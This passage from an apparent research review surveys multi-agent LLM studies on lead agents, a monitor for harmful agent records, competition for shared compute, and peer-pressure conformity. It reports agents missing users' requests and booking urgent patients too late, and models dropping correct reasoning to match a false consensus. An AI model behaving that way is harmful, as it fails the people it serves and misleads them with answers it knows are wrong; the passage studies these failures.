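However, naming a single agent to receive the whole task at the start also lowered the score, to 61.5 when that agent was the most relevant one and 59.1 when it was chosen at random, compared with 72.8 when every agent received the task. No agent had all the tools, so a single recipient had to find the right helpers. When every agent received the task, the work still had owners, because the agents then made specific commitments to each other.

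The results come from only three runs of each system. The failures were explicit error messages, which are much easier to notice than a program that discharges sick patients without reporting an error. The first column also favours the new method, since its rules require agents to report important changes. The official task scores are a fairer comparison, although they measure completed work rather than prevented harm. The method also beat the best alternative on those scores, by 6.3 points.

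In a separate test that dealt more directly with harm, Nguyen and colleagues used their monitoring method to classify records of agent behaviour as harmful or safe. The small model Qwen3-4B caught 15% of the harmful records on its own and 82% with the method, but about a third of its warnings with the method were false alarms. The test covered only classification, so it doesn't show whether an agent that received a warning would have stopped the harm.

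### Agents that work for different people

The agents in the experiments above shared a goal. In *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), each agent serves a different user, and the users compete for a limited resource. *Worse Together* compares the group's performance with that of a single coordinator serving all the users. This tests whether naming a lead improves the use of a shared resource, not whether it prevents harm.

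In one environment, researchers' agents share a computing budget too small for all their jobs. As the teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the percentage of agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10% for Claude Sonnet 5, and from 82% to 25% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol. The number of active agents also fell for Sonnet 5, from between two and three to between one and two, but it rose slightly for GPT-5.6-sol, from about three to four. The larger teams worked on different scenarios, so team size may not explain all the change.

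Paliskara and colleagues then added a lead with no jobs of its own to the Claude teams. In some versions only the lead could change jobs, and in others it could only give advice. Every version beat the leaderless team at every size. In teams of four and eight, a lead instructed to rank jobs by value also beat the single coordinator. The lead did not need authority over the tools to help here, perhaps because the agents mainly needed a shared order of priorities, which an adviser can supply.

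In the other environments, a lead was less useful or the team could do without one:

- Four agents each try to get a software fix accepted before a deadline that not all of them can meet. Teams achieved 81% of the best possible value with Opus 5 and 78% with Sonnet 5. With a lead, a stated order of priority and an instruction to drop the last fix, both reached 97%. But Opus 5 agents that knew the order did about as well without a lead.
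- Personal assistants place a group order, and one user has a special request. Paliskara and colleagues reran orders that had ignored the request. When only a lead could place the order, 47.4% of the Opus 5 reruns honoured the request, compared with 45.5% when nothing had changed. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages raised this to 73.1%.
- Each urgent patient at a fully booked clinic has an agent that must find an appointment. Opus 5 teams succeeded for 70.5% of patients. Clearer instructions, including a ban on offering urgent patients an alternative to a same-day visit, raised this to 95.3% without any lead.

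The group orders failed mainly because the agent placing the order didn't know about the special request. The request had nearly always been sent to that agent, but in a third to a half of cases the agent had not yet read it. Unlike naming that agent as lead, the block puts the message in front of it.

At the clinic, every patient already had a named agent. In the version where information about a patient arrived over several calls, Opus 5 agents still missed some patients. For 57% of those patients, the agent that acted last had all the information it needed to recognise the urgency. Many agents booked a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. A named agent can have the duty and the information and still do too little, so its instructions have to state what counts as doing the job.

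### Pressure from imaginary colleagues

*The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Shehata and Li, 2026) measures whether a model sticks to its own reasoning when its peers appear to disagree, which is further removed from preventing harm. Shehata and Li gave one model a problem along with a wrong answer that up to five other models had supposedly agreed on. The other models took no part, and no agent had a duty to prevent anything.

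With two imaginary peers, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 100% to 43% on one set of problems, from 100% to 23% on another and from 98% to 9% on a third. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro also lost accuracy, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted the pressure on all three sets. In one condition, 68% of a model's private reasoning was sound but only 23% of its final answers were correct, so it had often worked out the right answer and then given the wrong one.

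Shehata and Li acknowledge that their set-up can't separate diffusion of responsibility, where an agent does less because others might act, from conformity, where an agent does the wrong thing because most of its peers seem to agree on it. Conformity seems the more natural explanation when the peers supply an answer. Naming a responsible agent remedies diffusion of responsibility but may do little about conformity.

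A model that resists false agreement can still be less safe in a team. Sonnet 4.6 held to its own reasoning throughout Shehata and Li's experiment, yet in Srinivasan and colleagues' news task its teams scored 14 points lower on safety than a single Sonnet 4.6 agent. Designers therefore need to test the team with the same division of work and lead that it will have in use.
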